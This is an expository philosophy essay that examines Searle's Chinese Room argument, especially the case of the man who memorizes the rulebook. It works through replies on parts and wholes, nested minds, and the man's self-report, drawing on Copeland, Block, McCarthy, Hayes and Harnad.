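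Put this way, the argument is that manipulating symbols by their shapes is never enough to give them meaning, and that the system does nothing else, so it does not understand Chinese. The argument doesn't mention the man, so it makes no difference whether he is the system or contains it. It also applies to the original room and doesn't need step 5. Memorizing the rulebook only helps the reader see the point, by removing the books and paper that might make the system look like more than a way of manipulating symbols.

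The weakness of this version is that defenders of strong AI deny its first premise, so Searle has to give a reason to accept it. In the 1990 article he says that the Chinese Room demonstrated it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reports that, on the usual view, the thought experiment is meant to support this premise. But the original room shows at most that a man can manipulate symbols without knowing what they mean, and defenders of the systems reply question whether that tells us anything about the system. If the premise rests on the original room, Searle has to answer the systems reply before he can rely on the premise, so he cannot use the premise to answer the reply.

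Searle has another way to support the premise, which he calls a logical truth in the same article. He imagines that the operator gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone looking in through the window takes them for stock market predictions. Searle argues that the symbols have no meaning of their own that would make one interpretation correct. This argument is about what gives symbols their meaning, and its strength doesn't depend on whether the operator has memorized anything.

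After 1980, however, Searle did not treat the memorized case only as an illustration. The 1982 passage ends with the old inference that the system cannot understand Chinese, since the man doesn't and there is nothing in the system that is not in him. The 1990 article draws the same conclusion in almost the same words. Readers can therefore fairly treat the case as an argument in its own right, as Copeland does with the 1980 text. If the system is only a part of the man, that argument fails unless step 3 is true. The argument from syntax does not need step 3, so a critic would still have to answer it even after finding a part of a person that could do something the person could not.

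## Whether a part of a person can understand what the person does not

If the system is only a part of the man once he has memorized the rulebook, Searle's argument depends on inferring that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. This inference relies on what Copeland calls the Part-Of principle, that no part of a person can do what the person cannot. Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, notes that Copeland attacked this principle in a 1993 book and again in his 2002 chapter "The Chinese Room from a Logical Point of View".

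The rule sounds more plausible the other way round, as the claim that a person can do whatever a part of him can do. We often credit people with what their parts do. If a woman's hand can grip a pencil, for example, she can too. But Searle never states the rule this generally, and he needs it only for understanding, so a narrower version might be true even if the general one is false.

### Letterboxes, cricket balls and tense logic

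A part of a person can sometimes do what the person cannot. A man cannot fit through a letterbox, for example, but his hand can. Searle could fairly say that this has nothing to do with the mind, but it means that his premise cannot rest on a general truth about parts and wholes. He needs a reason specific to minds or to understanding.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland argued in 2002 that a homunculus, or smaller agent, inside Searle's head might understand Chinese even though Searle does not. He compared it to the modules, or specialized parts of the mind, that solve tensor equations and so enable people to catch cricket balls. Tensor equations can relate measurements in one set of coordinates to measurements in another. A fielder's brain has a similar problem, because it must use the ball's position in his view to work out how to move his arm. If Copeland is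 right, a part of the fielder solves equations that he may be unable to solve on paper.

The example depends on what counts as solving an equation. An equation describes the ball's path, but nobody thinks the ball solves it. The fielder's brain might also get his hand to the right place without solving an equation, for instance by making him run so that the ball stays at a steady angle in his view. If so, no part of him is doing mathematics that he cannot do.

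Another of Copeland's examples avoids this difficulty. Researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's cortex, without harming his brain or his faculties, and wire it to a keyboard and a screen. The program proves theorems of tense logic, which deals with statements about the past and future. The man watches the formulas appear on the screen but doesn't understand them. Copeland concludes that a part of the man can prove the theorems although the man cannot.

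Damper calls the version of this story in Copeland's 1993 book "wildly imaginative and totally implausible". He has some sympathy with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who dismisses such inventions as "heroics". But this is a weak defence of Searle, because his own example, a man who memorizes a program large enough to pass for a native speaker, is also impracticable. If Searle's example can still refute strong AI, Copeland's can still refute a principle that is supposed to hold for everyone.

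Searle could insist that the man on the couch can prove the theorems because a part of him can. Copeland replies that Searle would then have to ignore the man's own denial. Searle's argument depends on the operator's denial that he understands Chinese, and it is hard to see why that denial should be good evidence if the other man's is not. Searle might answer that the two denials differ, because people are often wrong about what they can do, but it is harder to see how someone could be wrong about whether he understands a sentence. This answer treats understanding as a special case, so it would not support a principle about abilities in general.

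Copeland concludes from the couch example that the principle fails whenever a subsystem can do something and its output goes straight to the outside world. The proofs go from the man's cortex to the screen, and he plays no part in producing them. The memorized case differs because the operator deliberately works out each answer and writes it down himself. Searle could therefore accept the counterexample and claim that the principle still holds when a person produces the output himself.

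A person can produce an output without knowing what it is. The operator of Turing's paper chess machine, for example, writes down moves without knowing that they are chess moves. If he memorized the program, his ignorance of the game would still be a poor reason to deny that the process he carried out selected chess moves, even though he wrote them down himself.

### Restricting the principle to mental properties

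A narrower version of the principle says that if a person lacks a mental property, so do all his parts. The letterbox is not a counterexample to this version. Dennett and Boden's argument from levels also supports it independently: if only whole people see, understand or enjoy things, then no part of a person understands anything.

Searle cannot object in general to the idea that a part of a person understands, because he insisted in the dispute about digesting pizza that his brain understands English. He would have to argue that such parts understand only what the whole person understands, and the argument from levels does not support that.

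The argument from levels is also awkward for defenders of the systems reply. They used it to explain why the operator's ignorance reveals little about the original system, but it now seems to count against understanding in any system inside a man. They can answer that a subsystem is defined by what it does, not where it is. A system that can hold any conversation a native speaker could is in that respect more like a person than like a stomach, even if it is in somebody else's head. Searle would deny that this ability is enough to make it like a person in the way that matters.

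In the student essay *Copeland on Searle*, Braswell tests this version with a real medical case, blindsight, in which damage to the primary visual cortex prevents people from consciously recognizing objects in their visual field. Researchers put obstacles such as bins and filing cabinets in a hallway and asked a patient with blindsight to walk to the end. He walked around the obstacles easily, although he was not aware of them and could not explain why he had not gone straight. Braswell concludes that the patient's visual system understood that the obstacles were there, but the patient did not.

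"Understood" is too strong a word here, and it is safer to say that the visual system detected the obstacles. Braswell argues that there is understanding whenever information is causally related to a goal, but by that standard a robot vacuum cleaner understands furniture, and Searle would say that "understands" is only a metaphor there. Even detection counts somewhat against the principle, because detecting things by sight is at least close to being a mental property, and the patient would say that he had seen nothing.

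Someone defending the principle can reply that the patient himself detected the obstacles, since he walked around them, and was only unaware of detecting them. That is reasonable, but if a person can have a mental property without being aware of it, the operator might understand Chinese without being aware of it, and his sincere denial would not establish that he doesn't. Braswell presents Searle with this choice between the principle and the authority of the operator's own report. Searle can avoid the choice by treating detection and understanding differently, which again means restricting the principle to understanding.

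### Restricting the principle to understanding

The narrowest version says that if a person does not understand a language, no part of him understands it. Searle needs only this version, and ordinary experience supports it. When the language areas of a woman's brain process a story well enough to answer questions about it, she normally understands the story. We do not meet people who sincerely say they know no Chinese while some part of them converses in it.

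Defenders of the systems reply can explain this pattern without accepting the principle. In an ordinary brain, the parts that process language are connected to the rest. A woman who hears that the restaurant is on fire can leave, remember the warning and repeat it in other words. These connections are a good reason to say that she, and not just her language areas, understands the warning. They are missing in the memorized case, where the operator can write a correct answer about the burned hamburger without learning that there was a hamburger. Ordinary cases are therefore weak evidence about cases where the connections are absent.

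Copeland doubts that restricting the principle to understanding would save it. He imagines researchers getting a man's liver to emulate a brain while it stays in his body, with its own equipment for receiving messages and sending replies. He thinks such a liver would provide counterexamples for every form of cognition, including understanding. If the liver answered questions in Chinese, the man could still truthfully say he knew no Chinese.

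Whether this counts against Searle depends on what "emulate" means. If the liver only ran a program, he would deny that it understood anything. But if the researchers gave it all the causal powers of a Chinese speaker's brain, whatever those are, he would have to accept that it understood Chinese, because he thinks those powers produce understanding. The liver's owner would still not understand Chinese. This version of the example counts against Searle even if strong AI is false.

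Searle could answer that the altered liver would no longer be part of the man. A swab that a surgeon leaves behind is inside the patient without being part of him, and perhaps the same is true of a second thinking organ. But to give this answer, Searle needs a view about what makes something part of a person.

If every living organ in a man's body counts as part of him, his liver does, and the principle is false. If a part must also contribute to the person's own mental life, the principle is more plausible, but it is less clear that the memorized system is part of the man. The system depends on his memories and deliberate work, which favours Searle. But if it understands the hamburger story, that understanding contributes nothing to the man's thoughts about the story, because he has none. Searle needs a sense of "part" that includes the system and excludes the liver, and his 1980 article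 does not provide one.

### Whether the modules only compute

An obvious objection to Copeland's examples of the cricket ball and tense logic is that the modules compute without understanding. A part of the fielder may solve equations without understanding what an equation is, and the program in the kidnapped man's cortex may prove theorems without understanding that they are about time. The examples would then refute a principle about solving and proving, but not one about understanding.

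A defender of the systems reply might object that this assumes what is in dispute. That depends on how Searle uses it. If he says that the modules do not understand because nothing understands merely by computing, he assumes what strong AI denies, which he cannot do in an argument against strong AI.

He could also say, more modestly, that Copeland has not given an example in which both sides agree that a part understands something. This does not assume that computation is never enough, so a supporter of strong AI can accept it too. On the strong AI view, the right program produces understanding, and a program for catching balls is probably not the right one. The objection succeeds in this form, so the fielder and the man on the couch do not refute the narrowest version of the principle.

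But Searle offered the memorized case as a refutation of the systems reply, and it refutes the reply only if the principle is true. Two examples that fail to refute the principle do not show that it is true. If he defends the principle by saying that programs never produce understanding, he is relying again on the argument from syntax, which does not need the principle. The principle helps him only if he can support it without assuming that conclusion.

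### Principles against minds within minds

Support could come from a principle that no mind can exist inside another. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls such principles "anti-nesting" and, in a reply to François Kammerer, distinguishes unrestricted ones from restricted ones. Under an unrestricted principle, if something is conscious, none of its parts is conscious, and neither is any larger system it belongs to. A restricted principle rules out nested conscious beings only under some conditions.

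If the principle holds without exception, no part of a conscious being is conscious. The system the operator has memorized would then not be conscious, because it is part of him and he is conscious. To conclude that the system does not understand, Searle would also need the premise that understanding requires consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who reject his link between the two can hold that a program creates understanding without necessarily creating consciousness.

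If no conscious being can be part of another, Searle does not need the memorized case. The operator in the original room is conscious and is part of a larger system, so that system is not conscious. If understanding requires consciousness, the system does not understand Chinese, and the systems reply is false.

By itself, the principle implies only that the man and the system are not both conscious, which leaves open which of them lacks consciousness. Searle can add that the man is plainly conscious, since he is aware of the rules and the shapes, and conclude that the system is not. But some principles of this kind do specify which one lacks a mind, and the best-known early example gives the opposite of the result Searle needs.

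In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that being able to feel pain consists in having the right functional organization, meaning the right pattern of relations between inputs, internal states and outputs. He added that no organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that each have that kind of organization themselves. He included this condition to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain, and it does not rule out pain in the individual bees.

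Suppose that the man who has memorized the rulebook divides into a system with the organization of a Chinese speaker and the rest of him, which has the organization of an English speaker. A version of Putnam's clause for understanding would then imply that the man as a whole understands nothing, even English, but not that the Chinese system understands nothing. Searle could object that the man does not divide so neatly, because the system uses his memory and his knowledge of English. But then the clause does not apply to the man, and Searle still has no reason to deny that the system understands.

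Putnam's clause also has little independent support. Schwitzgebel, in *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015), complains that Putnam gave almost no reason for it. Block had attacked it in "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978) with a story about people smaller than our elementary particles who live in a distant region of the universe. They build spaceships the size of those particles and fly them so that the ships behave like the particles in our oxygen, carbon and other elements. You settle there without knowing this, and eat and breathe the imitation matter. Within a few years, your body consists mostly of ships and their crews.

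Block thought that you would still be able to think and feel pain. Your behaviour and brain chemistry would be the same, but Putnam's clause could imply that you had no mind because conscious beings were flying your particles. If Block is right about this case, a conscious being can have conscious beings among its parts.

The story also bears directly on the narrowest version of the Part-Of principle, because Block staffs each ship with experts on our elementary particles. If you know no physics, you contain beings who understand something you do not. Apart from their size, the crews are ordinary thinking creatures, so nobody can object that they only compute. It is also harder to dismiss them as merely living inside you than it is with the altered liver, because your body would fall apart without them. Searle could still deny that a crew member is part of you in the relevant sense, but he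 would have to explain why the memorized system is part of the man.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory offers a more recent principle. It holds, roughly, that how conscious a system is depends on how much information it integrates, and that when one candidate lies inside another, only the one that integrates more is conscious. Either the part or the whole could therefore lack consciousness. If the man memorized the rulebook, the answer would depend on measurements of how much information his brain and the system within it each integrate, and his failure to understand Chinese would not settle it.

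Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, objected that a principle like this has strange consequences. If voting made a country integrate more and more information, one further vote could make its citizens' consciousness suddenly vanish, even though the citizens themselves would be much the same as before. He thought this conflicted with a principle that appeals to many materialists, that beings with broadly similar behaviour, self-reports, functional sophistication and evolutionary history should not differ radically in whether they are conscious.

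*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel 2012) argues that materialists have no principled reason to rule out a conscious being whose parts are spread over a large area. An anti-nesting principle, on which no conscious being can contain another, would block the argument, because the United States contains conscious citizens. The country would then lack a mind, as the swarm does in Putnam's example of the bees. Searle needs the same kind of principle to rule out a mind in a part of the man rather than in the whole.

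People may find such principles attractive for a reason Searle could not accept. In *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, Barnett (2008) argues that, on our naive conception, a conscious being must be simple, meaning not composed of other things. He lists Searle's claim about programs and understanding among the views this intuition may have influenced. If the intuition is why a second mind inside the operator seems absurd, a conscious brain should seem absurd too, since a brain has billions of parts.

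Searle would do better with a narrower principle, perhaps that when a person deliberately carries out every step of a process, the process cannot produce understanding that the person lacks. This would cover the memorized case without ruling out Block's crews or the altered liver, because you do not fly the ships and the man does not operate his liver. It would also avoid Putnam's result that the man is the one who loses his mind. But the memorized case cannot be evidence for this principle, because the two sides dispute whether the process produces such understanding in that case. Searle would need some other reason to think that a person who does all the work must share in any understanding that results.

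## Two language systems in one man

Searle expected defenders of the systems reply to look for a Chinese speaker inside the man who has memorized the rulebook. In his version of their reply, one subsystem of the man understands English, another understands Chinese, and "the two systems have little to do with each other". On this view, when the man truthfully says that he knows no Chinese, he is reporting on the English subsystem. The Chinese subsystem is the man considered only as a manipulator of symbols who follows the rules to answer Chinese questions in Chinese.

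Searle was willing to use the "jargon" of subsystems only for a moment. Against the reply, he argued that the two subsystems are not remotely alike, that the Chinese one is no better off than the man was originally, and that it is simply part of the English one.

### What the Chinese subsystem knows

According to Searle, the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, and it knows what the word "hamburgers" stands for. It also knows that it is being asked questions, and it answers them by drawing inferences from the story. The Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle comes after which.

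Searle's account of what the Chinese subsystem knows fairly describes what the operator knows about the Chinese symbols, but it is doubtful that it describes the subsystem. The operator is the one who compares the shapes and notices which follows which. Searle himself shifts from the subsystem to the man when he writes that "all he knows" is that symbols come in at one end, that he manipulates them by rules written in English, and that other symbols go out at the other. A subsystem that understood only Chinese would not know that there were rules or that they were in English.

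Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this objection in a commentary printed with Searle's article. He wrote that the man is aware of manipulating symbols but does not know what larger task he is engaged in. The system he carries out performs that task but is unaware of the symbol manipulation, just as people do not know how their own brains process language. A woman who understands the story of the burned hamburger cannot say which of her neurons fired as she read it.

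If Wilensky is right, Searle's description of the Chinese subsystem as knowing only that one squiggle follows another is wrong on both sides' views. If the subsystem understands Chinese, it knows that the customer left without eating and knows nothing about squiggles. If it understands nothing, it doesn't know that one squiggle follows another either.

Searle put the point better in his published reply to the commentators, where he said that the Chinese subsystem attaches no meaning to the symbols. This claim is about the subsystem itself rather than the operator's point of view, but the operator's ignorance doesn't support it. Searle would have to derive it from his argument from syntax, which doesn't require the man to memorize the rulebook.

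The two subsystems clearly differ in one respect. The man's English is connected to his eyes, his hands and his memories of meals, so he can point to a hamburger or order one. If the program is like Schank's and only answers questions about restaurant stories, the Chinese subsystem can do neither, and Searle is right that it has far less than the English one.

Searle, however, meant his argument to cover any program, including one good enough to pass for a native speaker in unrestricted conversation. Cole argued in 1991 that such a program would have to deal with questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The Chinese answers would come from the program and its database, and nothing about Searle would affect them except his industriousness. The Chinese subsystem would therefore at least appear to have its own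 life history and opinions, which makes the two subsystems more alike than Searle allowed. He had already granted that both would pass the Turing test, and he could accept this further likeness while still denying that both understand.

### Whether the subsystem is better off than the man

In the original room, the man had the symbols and the rules but understood no Chinese. The Chinese subsystem has the same symbols and rules, so Searle thought his opponents gained nothing by attributing the understanding to the subsystem instead of the man.

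This is a fair answer to anyone who merely asserts that a subsystem must understand, because calling some of the man's memories and activities a subsystem gives no reason to think that they understand anything. Wilensky imagined asking the man, in a note written in Chinese, whether he understands Chinese. By following the rules, the man produces a Chinese reply that means "Of course I do." When asked the same question in English a moment later, he says he doesn't. Searle replied that the Chinese note doesn't make it any more plausible that something in the man understands, and he was right, because the rules would produce that note whether or not anything in him understood Chinese.

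"No better off" is much weaker as an argument that the subsystem does *not* understand. The man has the rules in the sense that he can recite and apply them, whereas they describe how the subsystem works. Suppose a neurologist who knows no Chinese memorized a complete description of a Chinese speaker's brain. She would be in much the same position as the man, able to work out which neurons would fire next without learning what the speaker was thinking about. It would be a mistake to conclude that the speaker was no better off than she was.

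Searle would answer that the speaker has a brain with the right causal powers, while the subsystem has only a program. That may be so, but then his denial that the subsystem understands rests on his view of what programs can do, and no longer on the man's failure to understand Chinese.

The computer scientist Donald Perlis made a similar complaint in an electronic debate published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues 1992). According to the theory Searle attacks, a mind can arise at a higher level from steps that are not themselves mental. Perlis said that Searle begs the question by simply denying that anything at the higher level understands. The psychologist Stevan Harnad, defending Searle, replied that the Chinese Room was meant as a thought experiment, not a proof. He argued that the theory had looked plausible but leads to the implausible conclusion that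 something in the man understands Chinese, which counts against it. Perlis answered that this conclusion is just the theory itself.

Harnad's defence is reasonable but limited. People often accept a theory before thinking through its implications, and someone who had accepted strong AI might give it up after imagining that the man has memorized the rulebook. But Searle's remark that the subsystem is no better off than the man gives no further reason to reject strong AI to a reader who has imagined this and does not find a second understander implausible.

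### Being part of the English subsystem and depending on it

Searle's remaining objection is that the Chinese subsystem is "simply a part of the English subsystem", one that manipulates meaningless symbols according to rules in English. The man carries out every step deliberately and can follow the rules only because he understands English, so the Chinese answers would stop if he lost his English.

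These facts show that the Chinese subsystem depends on the English one, but one thing can depend on another without being part of it. A chess program stops if the interpreter running it crashes, but it is not part of the interpreter, which could run a payroll program next without changing. Similarly, the man could forget the Chinese rules, memorize rules for Korean, and speak the same English as before.

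Suppose someone translates the rulebook into French, and a man who speaks only French memorizes it. He would give the same Chinese answers as the English speaker, by making the same changes to the same symbols in the same order. By Searle's reasoning, the Chinese subsystem would now be part of a French subsystem. But it would handle Chinese exactly as before, because the language of the rules matters only to the person who has to read them.

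Searle could reply that the English-speaking man does everything the Chinese subsystem does. When it passes from one state to the next, the only change is that the man remembers 193 instead of 17. This is true, and Searle is right to call one subsystem part of the other if we identify parts by where things happen and what they are made of. Defenders of the systems reply identify a subsystem by what it does. By that standard, reading English instructions and conversing in Chinese are different jobs, even if the man does the second by doing the first.

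Even if we accept Searle's sense of "part", his argument still needs an unsupported premise. Searle infers that the Chinese subsystem doesn't understand Chinese because the English subsystem containing it doesn't. This is the same whole-to-part inference as before, with the English subsystem in place of the whole man. It also fits badly with his insistence that the two subsystems are not remotely alike, because if a part can be so different from the whole that contains it, the whole is a poor guide to what the part understands.

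Searle seems to have put less weight on this objection later. In his reply to the commentators, he listed three objections that McCarthy and Wilensky had failed to answer, and this was not one of them. He kept the objection that the Chinese subsystem attaches no meaning to the symbols. The other two were that only the Turing test motivates the systems reply, and that the reply would make digestion count as understanding.

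### Jekyll and Hyde

Searle attributed to his opponents the view that the man contains two subsystems that have little to do with each other. This is a poor description of a man who produces every Chinese answer by following rules in English, and several critics proposed a better one. In Block's version, an English system implements a Chinese system. The man thinks about instructions and his memorized library, and these thoughts make the Chinese system run.

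In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy compared the man who has memorized the rules and the process he carries out in his head to Mr Hyde and Dr Jekyll, the two personalities who share one body in Robert Louis Stevenson's story. The man is Hyde, and the process, which conducts a written conversation in Chinese, is Jekyll. McCarthy expected everyone to agree with Searle that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but he contended that Jekyll does, provided that "certain other conditions for understanding" are met. He did not list these conditions in the commentary, but including them means he was not claiming that every program that produces Chinese sentences understands them.

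McCarthy then pointed out that Stevenson's Jekyll and Hyde seem to "time-share" the body, whereas in Searle's story one character interprets a program that specifies the other. Time-sharing is a computing term for letting several users or programs take turns on one machine, and none of them does another's work. In Searle's story, Hyde is working the whole time Jekyll converses, because each of Jekyll's sentences takes a great many small acts of Hyde's. If Hyde falls asleep halfway through a sentence, Jekyll stops too, but Hyde can give up the program and carry on as before.

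Perlis described the same arrangement as a stack of levels, like those in a computer. Searle's brain produces his mind, and his mind, by following the rules, produces another mind above it. Perlis said that these are not "parallel minds going on in spite of each other", since one produces the other. A defender of the systems reply can therefore agree with Searle that the Chinese system depends entirely on the English one. Searle can't use this dependence to prove that the Chinese system understands nothing, because he thinks his own understanding depends on neurons, none of which understands English.

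Patrick Hayes, another computer scientist in the 1992 debate, agreed that Searle's argument fails but denied that the man implements the program. When an instruction reaches a computer's processor, it causes the machine to change state, and nothing inside the computer reads the instruction and decides to obey it. The man reads each rule, chooses to follow it and can rest before going on. Hayes compared him to a programmer who traces through a program with pencil and paper to find a mistake. The programmer is simulating a computer that runs the program, but the program is not running.

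If Hayes is right, we can't conclude anything from the man's ignorance of Chinese about computers that do run such programs. But the objection is also awkward for the systems reply, because if the program is not running in the original room or in the man's head, neither case contains a working Chinese system that could do the understanding.

Hayes suggested a way of telling the two apart. A questioner asks the man something in Chinese and, while he is working on the answer, asks him in English how it's going. The man might tell the questioner to shut up because he is trying to keep track of all the rules. Or he might behave like a Chinese speaker who knows no English, in which case Hayes would be more willing to say that the program was running. Hayes thought this second outcome would require the program to take over the man's attention, hearing and voice while the man himself went into a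 kind of coma.

### A nine-to-five job

Block had an example in which a man behaves in the second way without any coma. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* reprints it with Searle's answers as a dialogue between the two. A man takes a job simulating a Chinese speaker. He comes in on Monday morning after a relaxing weekend, and his employer pays him to follow the program until five. He puts all his effort into working out the program's next instruction and does not try to guess what people are saying to him.

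During working hours he follows the program in all his responses, and the program describes a real Chinese speaker. If someone addresses him in English, he asks them in Chinese to speak Chinese. Or he may say a badly pronounced "No speak English", a phrase the Chinese speaker once memorized. The man himself may fail to recognize it as English. After he stops work at five, he reacts to Chinese like anyone else who speaks only English.

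The only lapses are the man's occasional glances at his watch. Block compares these to the noise and heat that a computer gives off. They come from the thing that runs the program and would not be part of a description of the program. The man's Chinese replies at work can therefore be attributed to one system and his glances to the other.

This man outwardly passes Hayes's test, but he is awake, consciously follows rules and will stop when his shift ends. The test seems to measure how strictly someone keeps to the program, not whether he reads the instructions or they act on him directly. It is also not obvious that the power to stop should matter so much, since an ordinary computer interrupts its programs many times a second to run others. Block disagreed with Hayes in their debate and saw no reason why a conscious person could not really implement a program.

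The English system is active throughout the day and evening. It carries out the program from nine to five, and the Chinese system is active only during those hours. The two systems therefore don't take turns, although the arrangement may look like time-sharing. In McCarthy's terms, the English system is Hyde, and Jekyll exists only while Hyde is working.

The phrase "No speak English" is also a problem for Searle's claim that the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one. The man uses his English to say the phrase, but he says it because of what the simulated speaker once memorized, not because of what he himself knows of English. Searle could answer that this still doesn't require a second understander. An actor playing Hamlet also stays in character, ignores coughing in the audience and goes home as himself, and nobody thinks Hamlet is a second person in the actor's body.

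The comparison is imperfect, because Shakespeare wrote Hamlet's lines in advance, whereas the program has to find a sensible answer to whatever anyone asks. Searle had accepted from the start that the program could do this, but he denied that doing so amounts to understanding. Block's story makes it much easier to see how two systems could share one man, but it gives no separate reason to think the Chinese-speaking system has thoughts.

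### Levels of description

Haugeland objected in 2002 that Searle asks the wrong question about the case where the man memorizes the rulebook. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haugeland says Searle asks what it would be like if he were "consciously to implement" the operations that, according to the theory, are enough to implement another mind. Answering that question would tell us what it is like to implement the operations, but not what, if anything, it is like to be the resulting mind. The encyclopedia describes the mistake as a level-of-description fallacy.

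The same activity can be described at two levels. At the lower level, the man looks up a shape in the book he remembers, memorizes a circle for sheet B and replaces 17 with 193. At the higher level, someone asks whether the customer ate his hamburger and gets the answer no. The lower-level description doesn't mention hamburgers, just as a description of a chess computer's circuits doesn't mention bishops. Haugeland objects that Searle describes the lower level correctly but mistakes this for a description of the higher one.

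Searle could accept that there are two descriptions but deny that they are equally good. In his view the information in the Chinese symbols exists only "in the eyes of the programmers and the interpreters". If he is right, the higher level is a way of talking about the man and not something going on in him.

Block gives a reason to take higher levels more seriously than this. He compares explaining what a desktop computer does by its program with explaining it by its circuits. Only the circuit explanation covers breakdowns caused by overheating. But the program explanation also applies to machines built in other ways, such as from gears and pulleys, and it makes simple predictions that would be absurdly complicated in terms of circuits. Block concludes that the program level is as real as the circuit level.

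He borrows a smaller example from Putnam. A round peg one inch in diameter will not go through a square hole whose diagonal is one inch, because the sides of the hole are only about 0.71 inches long. This explanation holds for wood, glass or any other rigid material. A complete account of the molecules in one board would add detail, but it would not show that the geometrical explanation was mistaken.

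If the memorized case is similar, a conversation about hamburgers can be going on even though the man is only following rules. But Block adds, in Searle's favor, that being able to describe a system in some vocabulary does not show that there is a genuine level of explanation there. Besides, a description of a program may mention only symbols and the operations on them, and Searle never doubted that those were real. Haugeland is right that the man's experience of following the rules is no guide to the higher level, but his charge doesn't establish that understanding occurs there.

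### Multiple personality

In 1984, Cole compared the memorized case to multiple personality to make the idea of a second understander in one head seem less strange. People with this condition seem to have two or more personalities, and one may know nothing about another. If the memorized case is similar, the fact that the English speaker doesn't know what the Chinese answers mean does not show that nobody understands them.

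Multiple personality is closer to Stevenson's story than to Searle's. The personalities usually take turns, and each draws on the brain directly. None of them brings another into being by following a rulebook. Searle could therefore accept that such a patient's brain houses two understanders and still deny that the man with the memorized program is a similar case, because he thinks that brains produce understanding and programs do not. The comparison is also in some doubt medically, because psychiatrists, who now call the condition dissociative identity disorder, disagree about how separate the personalities are.

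The philosopher David Chalmers gave a description in 1996 that fits the rule-following better. He called the operator a "demon" who only ensures that the right causes have their effects. He suggested thinking of the Chinese Room as two mental systems that occupy one space but are distinguished by their organization. The pattern of relations among the Chinese symbols is quite different from the pattern among the operator's own thoughts, even though the operator's work sustains both. We can therefore count the systems by their organization instead of their location. But to conclude that the Chinese system has a mind, we must also assume that the right organization is enough for one, and Searle rejects that.

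Some philosophers, including Cole in his later work, go further and hold that the running program would create a new agent that understands, distinct from the system and all its parts. On this view, known as the virtual mind reply, looking for a subsystem that understands is a mistake.

Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, who also commented on Searle's article, accused him of assuming without argument that no other mind could be based on his mental processes without his knowing it. Searle denied this and said that, for all he knew, there could be such a mind. He did assume that nobody can understand Chinese without knowing the meaning of any Chinese words, and he applied this to himself and to every subsystem that his critics placed inside him. Defenders of the two-subsystem reply can accept that assumption too, because they think the Chinese subsystem does know what the words mean.

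## Whether the man would know if Chinese were understood

Searle's evidence that nothing in the man understands Chinese comes from the man. He has memorized the rulebook and answers every question in Chinese, but if someone asks him in English whether he understands Chinese, he says no. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that he doesn't, but they disagree about whether he can also tell that nobody else in his head does.

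### What his report can show

We can test whether the man understands Chinese without relying on his word about himself. If we show him the Chinese word for hamburger and ask him to point to one, he can't. If we ask him in English what the last question was about, he can only describe shapes.

The man's denial that he understands Chinese and his failure on these tests are much weaker evidence about whether there is a second understander in him. They give us no reason to prefer either view, because we would expect both results whether nothing in him understands Chinese or a separate system in him does but its thoughts never reach him.

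The man's report that he understands no Chinese is strong evidence against a second understander only if he would probably notice one. Searle's supporters can say that he very likely would, because he does all the work himself. Searle's critics think he could do all the work without noticing a second understander.

### Block's objection and the clinical cases

According to Block, Searle in effect argues that the Chinese system has no thoughts because the man is not aware of them. Block calls this argument invalid and adds that in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of the others.

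A single genuine case of multiple personality would refute the general inference that a mental state is absent if the person is unaware of it. If one personality is worrying about her sister and another knows nothing about it, the second one's sincere denial doesn't show that nobody in that head is worrying. But Block makes the point in one sentence and describes no patients. The evidence that one personality is unaware of another also comes largely from what patients say, which is the same kind of testimony Searle's argument depends on. Someone who doubts that the personalities are really separate can doubt those reports too.

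Split-brain patients provide firmer evidence, because experimenters can control what each half of the brain receives. Surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains, usually to treat severe epilepsy. In the classic experiments, researchers flashed a picture so that only the right half received it. A patient would typically say he had seen nothing, yet his left hand could pick out the matching object. The left half usually controls speech, so his spoken report left out something the right half had registered. Researchers still disagree about whether such a patient has one stream of consciousness or two.

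Block described a 1973 experiment by Lackner and Garrett in his 1990 commentary on Searle's *Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion and Cognitive Science*, an article about unconscious mental states. People wore headphones that played different speech into each ear, and they attended to only one ear. They could report what the attended speech was about, but only superficial features of the other speech, such as whether the speaker was a man or a woman. Yet when an attended sentence was ambiguous, the speech in the other ear made them favour one of the sentence's two readings. They had apparently processed some of the meaning of the unattended speech without being able to report it.

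This is better evidence for Block than multiple personality is, because it involves ordinary people and the meaning of sentences. However, the unattended speech affected how the listeners understood what they were attending to. When the man memorizes the rulebook, the Chinese story has no such effect on his own thoughts about restaurants or anything else.

The memorized case also differs from all three examples in that the man consciously performs every step that produces the Chinese answers, whereas a split-brain patient, for instance, does not deliberately carry out what the silent half of his brain does. Searle's supporters can reasonably say that much less could therefore escape the man's notice.

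Block answers that the man may not be aware of what he is doing under the relevant description. A knitter who follows a chart row by row is aware of every stitch but may not know that she is making a picture of a swan. But Searle thinks understanding differs from a picture, which can exist without anyone experiencing it.

### Searle's periscope

In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) defends Searle by trying to show that strong AI itself implies that the man can check whether the computer understands. This defence does not depend on the man being able to notice a second mind.

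Harnad came to this view reluctantly. He edited the journal that published Searle's 1980 article, and at first found its argument trivial. He planned to criticize Searle, but he found other people's objections to the argument in an online discussion group so poor that he spent his time there answering them. Searle eventually told him that they agreed on the essential point.

Harnad restates Searle's target as computationalism, the view that mental states are simply the states something is in when it runs the right program. On this view, a program on a disk does not think, because something physical has to run it, but the physical details make no difference to the mental state. Harnad calls this implementation-independence, and his defence of Searle depends on it. If understanding consists only in running a particular program, then when two very different machines run it, either both understand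 or neither does.

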